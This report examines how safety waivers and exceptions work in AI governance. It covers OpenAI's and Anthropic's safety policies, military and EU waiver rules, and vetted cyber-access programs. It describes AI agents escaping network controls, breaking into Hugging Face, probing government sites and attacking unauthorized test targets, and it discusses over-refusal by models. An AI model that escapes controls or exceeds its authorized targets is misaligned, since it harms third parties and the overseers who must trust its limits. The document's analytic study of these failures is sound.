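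In that post, OpenAI both designated Astra Critical and cleared it for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. The instruction to halt never took full effect, because by the time OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical, it had also decided that the safeguards were good enough.

In OpenAI's defense, it had delayed parts of Astra's development for weeks and used the time to build those safeguards. According to its post, the safeguards had to prevent malicious users from using Astra for serious attacks, and quickly detect and contain unauthorized actions by the model itself. But OpenAI published these requirements when it announced that Astra met them. After O-ring erosion had appeared, NASA similarly calculated how much it could tolerate. Both limits may have been reasonable, but nobody could have used them beforehand to stop the work.

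For the tests, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach and left out its production safeguards. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests. By the cautious bound used earlier for the shuttle, Astra's true rate could still be almost 10 percent if it was tested 30 times, but at most about 0.1 percent if it was tested 3,000 times.

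Astra also refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests in a set of deliberate attempts to bypass its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI added further safeguards and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers.

### The September pause

On September 20, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. In its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

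OpenAI stopped the affected run, then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system for further gaps by attacking it. The company announced this within hours of disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It was the second halt in three months, and OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again.

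OpenAI responded to this near miss better than people did in the spacecraft and rover experiments. It treated the failed assumption as the problem and stopped work that depended on the same assumption. It could have recorded the episode as a minor fault, now repaired, because reaching a chatbot is much less serious than breaking into another company.

Training had resumed by October 24, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that before training resumed, the company had its strongest models attack the new defenses, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Such testing is meant to find the limits of safe operation before an accident happens, which is close to what Rasmussen recommended.

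OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so the company losing money and time from the pause also decided when to end it. The pause lasted four weeks, long enough to be expensive, and nothing suggests that OpenAI cut it short. But the arrangement offers no protection if a rival is about to release a better model and OpenAI becomes confident more easily.

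Anthropic, once known for its promise to pause, carried on that same summer while OpenAI paused. In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies had different models and incidents, so the contrast doesn't show which was right, but it does suggest that a written commitment is a poor guide to what a company will do.

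### Drift or open revision?

On a charitable reading, the companies wrote rules for models nobody had yet built, found that some of the rules did not work, and openly replaced them. Anthropic published its reasons, and anyone can compare the old and new texts. Anthropic also considered defining the missing upper safety levels so that compliance was easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Doing so would have been much worse than an open revision, because the commitment would have looked intact.

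The submarine program's record also supports the charitable reading, since its requirements, unlike many of NASA's, were achievable. Anthropic's requirements seem to have worked where they were achievable. The company says its policy pushed it to build filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025.

Anthropic had written the pause commitment for the situation it described in 2026. In its 2023 policy, the company said it would pause if it could build models faster than it could make them safe. When it found that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone, it had a reason to prepare for a pause. Instead, it removed the commitment before reaching the levels where it expected the requirements to be hardest to meet.

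The usual reply is that a pause by one careful company would leave the lead to less careful ones. This may be true, and a company at the front can also do safety research on the most capable models. But both points applied equally in September 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. The argument can also be used indefinitely, because there will nearly always be a less careful rival.

Barkett and colleagues' test of whether a revision follows safety information or competition gives different results for the two companies. OpenAI announced its August changes, most of which tightened its controls, after a breach and alarming test results. Anthropic's first reason, the ambiguity of its tests, was also safety information, but ambiguity alone would normally justify more caution, and Anthropic did apply the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. Its other two reasons concern what governments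 and other companies had failed to do.

The February revision therefore looks like an open change made partly under competitive pressure. It doesn't quite fit normalization of deviance as Vaughan described it, because Anthropic did not come to regard the danger as acceptable. Anthropic still publishes the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should have, and its risk reports must address the gap between those safeguards and its own. This keeps a version of the stricter standard visible, which NASA failed to do.

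The risk reports could still become a formality, as the Navy's mitigation plans did. If Anthropic's reports list the same gaps every few months with the target dates pushed back, readers should conclude that the reports have become one.

OpenAI's case is harder to classify because it spent heavily on new controls and stopped work twice, yet the strictest instruction in its framework never fully applied to the first model that met the definition. The explanation could be that the company took the risk seriously but also wanted to release the model.

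A change in how people use the argument from defense may matter more than either revision. In 2023, Anthropic thought AI's usefulness in defense might help justify loosening its rules during an imminent global catastrophe. In September 2026, Pachocki called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

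They work for different companies, and Pachocki was not proposing to break any rule. But a reason once given for an extreme emergency had become a reason for the ordinary pace of work. Unlike a reactor emergency, the danger from other AI systems will not end on a particular day, and each company's new models add to the danger that the others cite.

### Who can check from outside

Neither company has anything like the Navy's technical authority. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic's 2023 policy made one staff member responsible for ensuring that the company carried out its commitments and for reporting to the board every quarter. These officials can object, as NASA's chief engineer and head of safety did in 2006, but the people responsible for their company's products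 can overrule them.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy added a requirement that independent experts review its risk reports in certain circumstances and comment publicly on the company's reasoning. The experts must see the reports with little or nothing redacted. Anthropic chooses the experts but says they will have no major conflicts of interest. As of February 2026, none of its models required such a review, although the company was running trials.

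Public criticism from reviewers who have read the full report would be valuable, because they could point out that a risk argument had changed without notice since the previous report. But the reviewers cannot block a release. Anthropic also decides whether a model has reached the point where review is required, so it would be worth having them check that decision first.

Outsiders can see more if they work inside the company. After the Hugging Face breach, three outsiders worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Two were staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to their report, OpenAI removed no information that was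 important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

This is a real improvement on the oversight of Davis-Besse, where the regulator relied on the owner's description of the reactor lid, but it is still well short of an inspection. OpenAI invited the investigators, could redact their report, and could decline to invite them next time. An evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody makes a threat. The disclosure about redactions helps because readers can at least see where the company intervened.

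METR has also proposed that companies systematically log cases in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers or users, and allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. A shared log would give outsiders a count of these cases that they could follow from year to year. Nuclear regulators have such a count for enforcement discretion, but nobody yet has one for AI.

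Outside evaluators also need insiders who will tell them where to look. If a company dismisses a safety researcher for sharing sensitive information with an evaluator, it may have had good reasons to protect that information, such as preventing someone from stealing a model or repeating an attack. The researcher may also have broken a legitimate rule while doing something useful.

Outsiders could not settle the dispute without knowing what the researcher had shared, but it would affect other staff the same way whoever was right. An employee who is unsure what she may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator will not know what she left out.

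An AI company could borrow from Portsmouth Naval Shipyard's agreement with its union. It could agree in writing with its evaluators and staff on which subjects they may discuss freely, which need permission, and who must answer a request within a day.

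## Waivers in government rules for AI

An AI company can rewrite its safety policy whenever its leaders agree to. Governments can bind their own officials more tightly, because a law can require officials to tell someone outside their agency each time they waive a rule. The AI rules for the US military, US civilian agencies and the European Union all allow exceptions, but they differ a good deal in who finds out when one is used.

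### The waiver for autonomous weapons

The US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. US policy does not ban these weapons, but the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires many of them to pass a senior review before formal development and again before the military fields them. Three top officials must approve the weapon each time. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will break off an attack or ask for instructions if it cannot stay within the intended area and time.

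The exception is one sentence long. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgent need, set an end date, or require anyone to report the waiver. The emergency clause for nuclear reactors is far more demanding, even though a reactor operator may have ten minutes to decide while the deputy secretary probably has days.

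However, a weapons program that is behind schedule cannot request the waiver itself and has to persuade one of the reviewers to request it. The waiver also removes only the senior review, so the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

Many weapons never need a waiver because the directive exempts them from the review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. They also cover weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people. One example is a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Like the nuclear plants' separate rule for storms, a separate category for such weapons is sensible because nobody has to call a routine defensive need an emergency.

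The directive also sensibly requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings come to differ substantially from what officials approved. The weapon is compared with the approved version rather than the previous update, a comparison NASA failed to make with its O-rings. The rule still depends on somebody noticing when small updates add up to a substantial change.

The directive does not cover autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so an AI like the power company's would not need the review even if the military ran it.

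### What Congress can find out

The public record does not show whether a deputy secretary has ever granted this waiver. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had so far "been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or that those that met them had received waivers. In the second case, the exception would have completely replaced the rule. The first is plausible, given how broad the exemptions are, but Human Rights Watch (2023) counted the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

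The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop (2026) described it as still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026.

*Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, part of the U.S. defense act for fiscal year 2025, requires a yearly report to Congress's defense committees. The report must list the weapons that officials have approved, refused, or excused from review by waiver, and those still under review. The first report was due at the end of 2025, and the requirement lapses at the end of 2029.

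The following year's act required faster notice. Under U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the secretary of defense must tell the committees about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. That is slower than the one hour allowed for nuclear plants, and a weapon could be in combat for most of a month before the committees heard of it. But the duty has no end date, and it covers any directive that replaces 3000.09.

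The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. Gallego asked what would reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the secretary must also give the committees an explanation of any change to the directive within 30 days. The committees could use those explanations to apply Barkett and colleagues' test of whether a revision responds to safety information or to competition.

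The reporting duties have gaps. The Pentagon must tell Congress how long it expects a waiver to last, but it doesn't have to send a second notice if the waiver lasts longer. Both kinds of report can have classified annexes, so the public may learn little. The largest gap is that neither report covers weapons that officials have judged exempt. If the Pentagon began to interpret the exemptions more generously, waivers and reviews would both become rarer, and the committees might take that as good news. NASA's fuel tank project kept its waiver count down in much the same way. Congress could close this gap with little extra work by requesting a list of exemptions, since officials are already supposed to document each one under the directive.

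### A board for removing barriers

In January 2026, the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, created a much broader way to waive requirements. Its new AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement (one imposed by the executive branch rather than Congress) that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy calls for eliminating "blockers" in areas including data sharing, security authorizations, contracting, hiring, and testing and certification, according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

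The ground for a waiver is delay rather than an urgent military need. Such a need is temporary, but almost every requirement slows something down, so almost every requirement qualifies for a waiver at every meeting.

A standing channel for exceptions is not bad in itself. Nuclear plants and airlines have them too, but an outside regulator or a repair deadline limits their use. The Pentagon's barrier-removal team belongs to the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, according to Air University, a US Air Force institution. The same under secretary receives monthly figures on the speed of AI projects and, under Directive 3000.09, oversees the early testing of autonomous weapons. An official responsible for both speed and testing has the same conflict that the Columbia board found in the shuttle program.

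The board's power seems to extend to the weapons directive, since the directive is Pentagon policy and not a statute. It might even extend to the testing rules that the urgent-need waiver does not cover. There is no public sign that the board has used its power this way. If it did, the Pentagon could argue that it did not have to notify Congress, because a waiver granted on the board's own authority was not a waiver "under" the directive.

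The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense act for fiscal year 2027 would largely rule out waivers of the existing review by writing it into law, because the board that grants them can waive only non-statutory rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected. The administration's budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two thirds, which could leave it without the staff to run the tests.

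### The case for speed

Officials argue that delay is dangerous. Hegseth said that barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". The White House memorandum states that rivals are fielding military AI with little regard for human oversight, and that earlier administrations held American forces back with "undue bureaucracy".

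This argument has some merit. Reviewers may face an inquiry if they approve a faulty weapon, but if they delay a good one for a year, they usually hear nothing about the soldiers who went without it. Old rules also accumulate, as NASA's shuttle waivers did, and the Pentagon's rulebook is unlikely to be in better order. The White House memorandum also requires testing and calls for standard test methods.

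*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the strategy wrongly treats oversight and speed as a zero-sum tradeoff and turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception".

Officials have the better case on duplicated paperwork, such as a security authorization that repeats another office's, but critics have the better case on testing, because a test can reveal that a weapon does not work, and there is no advantage in fielding such a weapon sooner. A waiver is a poor remedy even for a bad rule, because the rule remains in the regulations and an outsider would assume that it still applies. If the board keeps waiving the same requirement, the Pentagon should repeal it.

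The White House memorandum contains a much tighter exception, though it applies to a different kind of rule. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system that troops depend on. An agency may keep such a supplier for up to a year if national security requires it. The agency's head must report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, and cannot delegate the task. The agency could presumably grant another year when the first runs out, as governments did with pesticides, but its head would have to report that exception too.

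### Counting refusals

Most of the safeguards described so far involve counting exceptions, but the Pentagon has started to count refusals of counter-drone requests. In a September 2026 memo, Hegseth told reviewers to treat delay in handling these requests as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version dated November 5 requires senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that leads the counter-drone effort (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

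Unauthorized drones are a real threat to US bases. They have repeatedly flown over them, some apparently in coordinated swarms. A base commander who waits months for permission to use a radio frequency has a fair complaint, and recording the harm a refusal might cause corrects the bias toward delay.

Suppose an official reviews 100 requests to jam drones near airports, approves 95 and refuses five. The task force receives five reports of risk, all about the refusals. If two of the 95 approvals endanger airliners, the reports won't mention it, and the official will have learned that only refusals need explaining. The policy puts in writing the same reversed burden of proof that Lund faced at Thiokol.

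The task force also keeps hazard assessments and approved safety measures for counter-drone weapons, so it could record the risks of granting a waiver next to the risks of refusing one. A reviewer who had to write one line about each would have no reason to favor either decision.

### Civilian agencies

The main rules for US civilian agencies are in M-25-21, a memo that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to take precautions, such as testing before use, with "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a precaution for a particular use if the officer finds in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

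The first ground is hard to object to, because a precaution that makes people less safe defeats its purpose. The second is looser, because an agency short of testers could truthfully say that testing impedes its operations, just as the Navy could say that its ships in Japan had no time to train. The chief AI officer, who grants the waivers, is also supposed to promote the agency's use of AI and so has a reason to want them.

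The officer has to report waivers to the budget office, which can then see whether one agency relies on them far more than the rest. A count of waivers would miss other ways of running an AI without the precautions. An agency can decide that a use is not high-impact after all. Under the 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced, it could also ask the budget office for up to another year to comply. An extension looks more innocent than a waiver, but people whose benefits depend on an untested system are no better protected while the test is delayed.

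### Article 46 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps police assess evidence. The developer usually carries out the assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, allow a particular system into use before the assessment is finished, but only for exceptional reasons concerning public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets.

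The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, but the article does not specify the number of days. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so in principle the exception covers only missing proof of compliance. The US submarine program would not accept missing proof, and it is unclear how an authority could be confident about a system that nobody has finished assessing.

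In an urgent case, such as a specific and imminent threat to someone's life, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system before it is authorized, but they must request authorization during or after the use without undue delay. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard all the results.

The duty to discard results is a clever addition because it removes much of what police could gain from inventing an emergency. It works less well for results that officers can easily remember after deleting them, such as the name at the top of a list of suspects.

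The authority must tell the European Commission and every other member country about each authorization, leaving out sensitive police information. If any of them objects within 15 days, the Commission can have the authorization withdrawn. None of the US notices described here gives its recipient that power. But the authority has to report only the authorizations it grants, so the Commission's count would miss the police force most in need of attention, one that kept using the urgent route and kept being refused.

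Nobody yet knows how Article 46 works in practice, because the high-risk duties it allows exceptions from do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The power company might never need an exception. According to the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so the company's defensive AI would probably fall outside the high-risk category, just as military cyber tools fall outside the weapons directive.

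### Which exceptions could grow unnoticed

To see whether an exception is becoming routine, an overseer needs to know how often officials grant it and how often they apply the rule. Suppose the Pentagon approved nine autonomous weapons after review one year and waived the review for three others. If it approved one after review the next year and again waived the review for three, the share of cases waived would have risen from a quarter to three quarters, even though the number of waivers stayed the same.

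The defense committees can now compare waivers under Directive 3000.09 with approvals and refusals, because the yearly report lists all three. After 2029 they will still be notified of each waiver but will no longer receive the list of approvals. Extending the yearly report would keep the comparison possible.

Under Article 46, 27 governments and the Commission should also be able to see a rise in exceptions, at least in authorizations. The budget office could detect a rise among civilian agencies if it counted extensions and reclassified uses together with waivers.

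A rise in waivers is most likely to go unnoticed at the Barrier Removal Board. The board can waive requirements every month on a ground that applies to nearly any rule, and there seems to be no public count of its waivers. Even a published count would be hard to interpret, because the board exists to remove requirements and its members could reasonably see more waivers as success.

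## Exceptions for defenders: access to restricted AI for cybersecurity in 2026

Even where no government rule covers the power company's defensive AI, the developer of the underlying model sets its own restrictions. In 2026, the leading AI developers blocked most hacking-related work in the models they sold to the public, then made exceptions for defenders they had vetted.

### Why safeguards get in defenders' way

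Defenders and attackers both start by looking for flaws in software, because the same discovery can help someone write a patch or break in. In April, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

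The next step, writing an exploit, is just as ambiguous. Security teams often write these programs, which take advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is serious. A criminal could ask an AI for the same exploit in the same words.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's general models have safeguards that block most cyber work. OpenAI's models are also strict. In a test described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining exploits together. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

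Anthropic foresaw the problem in its 2023 safety policy, which provided for "tiered access" to let a small group of vetted users get dangerous capabilities for legitimate work, such as finding flaws to fix. This is a kind of standing waiver, so those users can rely on it every working day without claiming an emergency.

### The access programs

OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. According to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*, OpenAI wanted access to be as broad as possible without opening powerful cyber capabilities to everyone. "Democratizing cyber defense" was the first of five pillars in the action plan it published in April. That month, Anthropic started with a much smaller group, giving about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

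By the fall, both companies had sorted their vetted users into tiers. OpenAI calls its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and sets out the rules in a user guide. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) describes Anthropic's three tiers in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*.

| Tier | Who can get it | What the company allows | What limits remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals of defensive work by some general models | Standard safeguards on the strongest general models |
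| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Attack-style testing with GPT-5.6-Cyber; fewer refusals by the Astra model | Stronger verification and access controls |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organizations with separate approval | Finding and testing flaws with OpenAI's strongest cyber model | Requests only from approved networks by default |
| Anthropic, defensive | Public bodies, companies, universities | Security operations and analysis of flaws | No attack testing |
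| Anthropic, red team | Organizations that test defenses by attacking them | Simulated break-ins | Blocks on work that could cause mass damage |
| Anthropic, specialized | A few organizations that test power grids, air traffic, bank transfers and similar systems | The widest access | Joint vetting of new applicants with the US government |

OpenAI uses separate software to screen requests before the model answers, and it also trains the model itself to refuse some of them. Daybreak Blue removes the screening software, but this raised the completion rate on the test of advanced requests only from 1.5 to 2.0 percent. Daybreak Red offers a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less, and it completed 95.0 percent of the requests. For example, it wrote a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies in Chrome.

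The 2 percent result understates Blue's usefulness because the test left out routine work such as analyzing malicious software. For attack-style work, though, there is almost no intermediate level of access between the two tiers, so a security team that needs help with one exploit has to apply for access that covers nearly all exploits.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, at first to only a few customers because of fears that attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). OpenAI rates the model Critical, as it did Astra. In early use on Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Mozilla has since fixed many of them.

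OpenAI checks the identity of vetted users, monitors their use and makes them sign legal statements. Individuals must sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to use the account. OpenAI gave existing users until October 1 to meet this condition or lose access. Customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain must set up a separate process for safety checks to use GPT-6 Cyber.

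Approval also has no effect until someone turns on the reduced refusals. They are off by default in OpenAI's coding app. Programs that connected to earlier models could get the user's highest approved tier automatically, but since GPT-6.1 Terra they get standard safeguards unless the request specifies otherwise. This is a good design because it stops a team from using the exception by accident and leaves a record each time someone requests it. It is weaker when a programmer writes the setting into a script once and forgets it, as users of coding agents did with "don't ask again".

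OpenAI has relaxed what its models will help with, but customers on every tier may still use them only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. The power company's clause would lift that restriction. Under OpenAI's rules, the company could use GPT-6 Cyber to attack its own network as a rehearsal, but it could not use the model to disable a stranger's server, no matter how severe an attack the company was under.

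### Keeping the model on its target

Vetting can screen out dishonest users, but an honest user's AI can still attack the wrong computer. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face during a test for which OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails.

OpenAI drew on the breach to build a test called ExploitGym Honeypot. It gives a model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that are easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counts as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber committed violations in 5.51 percent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 percent. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed none.

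That is a large improvement in the behavior that matters most for a defensive AI. The test deliberately tempts the AI to go beyond its authorized targets, so it should do so less often in ordinary work. Still, at the lower rate, an AI that ran 1,000 assignments like those in the test each day would go beyond its authorized targets about five times a week.

The results make OpenAI's release decisions look odd. It limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers while opening GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had strayed almost 80 times as often, to every organization in Daybreak Red. Presumably, OpenAI reasoned that the stronger model would do more damage if criminals used it. But the older model may well be more dangerous to a clinic whose server it could stray into during someone else's security test. OpenAI's safety instructions and monitoring may offset some of that extra risk.

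### The order against Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity. The US government intervened a few days later.

On June 12, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, it switched the models off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. By Anthropic's account, this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could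 also find.

On June 14, fifty-four security professionals signed an open letter asking the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. According to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026), they accepted that the models were good at turning flaws into attacks, but pointed out that rival models, including Chinese ones, could also find insecure code. They argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason while adversaries were advancing quickly. They also asked for an open and scientific process for judging AI risks.

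By June 23, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect government networks, had lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026).

On June 26, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" US organizations. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) cites an unnamed source who put the number at more than 100. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and had shared details of its first users with the authorities.

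By October, Anthropic was again offering a Fable model, Fable 5.1, to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. The government still influenced who got the most access, because it now helped vet new applicants for Anthropic's top tier.

Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor. But if its description is right, the request that alarmed officials was one that any defender would make, which shows how hard it is to separate defensive from offensive use. Anthropic also acknowledged that people would probably find broader ways around Fable's safeguards eventually, and that no developer could currently prevent this.

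The order was too broad. The reported bypass concerned Fable, whose safeguards were meant to restrict the general public. It did not justify cutting off Mythos customers whom Anthropic had already vetted, unless officials distrusted the vetting or those customers' foreign staff. Reuters did report a fear that military intelligence users in China or Russia could misuse such models. The government could have imposed a narrower restriction, such as a temporary block on security work in Fable, much as the Navy set depth limits for faulty submarines. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the harm to defenders.

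Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that made the process transparent and fair. The government would also have to state what a developer must fix before a blocking order ends. Without such a condition, officials ended up lifting a general suspension by granting exceptions to it.

### The "safety penalty"

Some defenders think that vetted access still leaves them too dependent on AI companies. David Bianco, who writes for Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues that defenders face a "safety penalty" (Bianco, 2026, *The safety penalty*). When a model refuses to unpack malware or explain an exploit, an analyst has to do the work by hand, and during an attack the lost time helps the attacker. Attackers can avoid the penalty by choosing a model that doesn't refuse them. State-sponsored hackers whom AI companies had banned moved to models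 they ran themselves.

His main example is the Hugging Face breach. The company's usual AI model refused to help investigate, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). This delayed its response. Most organizations could not have switched so quickly, because running such models is not their business.

Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse, and either keep a less restricted model in reserve or use one that never refuses. He calls this "operational sovereignty", meaning that the defender has the final say over what its AI may do. In his view, restrictions were once worth accepting because the restricted models were much better, but open-weight models are now much closer in quality.

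Cisco has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells security products and incident response, and is one of the companies that OpenAI allows to build its cyber models into their products. The complaint about refusals is still credible, because Axios reported it independently and OpenAI's figures support it. Bianco's evidence that refusals help attackers is much weaker. The Hugging Face case is a single incident, and he does not say how long the delay was or whether it made the damage worse.

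His advice would also move defenders away from oversight. Like the Vanderbilt nurses who turned to the override, a security team that cannot get useful answers from a monitored model has a reason to turn to a downloaded one, which no outside company can monitor. This is a good argument for granting vetted access quickly, but it doesn't justify giving each team the final say, since the power company's duty officer already had the final say and the clause came into weekly use.

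Other experts doubt that the danger calls for such special measures. CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) quotes several who think familiar controls can largely manage the danger. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, lists monitoring what agents do, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behavior. Ciaran Martin, who used to lead Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within six to 12 months. Martin objected that the warning did not explain how the swarm would persist or escape the police.

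These experts were mostly responding to predictions of disaster, so they did not settle whether defenders need less restricted models. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments", also has a commercial interest because he works for the security company SentinelOne.

OpenAI's tests partly support the experts, because neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber got past fully hardened targets. But few real systems are fully hardened. Glasswing's members found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, about 33,000 of them high-risk. Fixing flaws is an ordinary security measure. These models are very good at finding flaws, but they are less useful if nobody makes the repairs. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the program had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

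The case for vetted access also depends on how often approved users cause harm. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor its user guide gives the number of customers who have lost access for misuse. The Hugging Face breach shows that an organization can unintentionally do serious harm with a less restricted model. CyberScoop reported that agents from Anthropic, Meta and others also hacked their way onto the open internet in the months before September. Investigators looking only for criminals among the approved users would miss cases like these.

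### Drift or planned widening

Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures on how many users they approved. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) give Anthropic's figures for June, and CyberMaterial gives OpenAI's.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Approved users |
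|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | About 50 organizations |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 200 organizations |
| June | Updated GPT-5.5-Cyber | About 30 partners |
| June 12 | Mythos 5 | No customers, after the US order |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US organizations |
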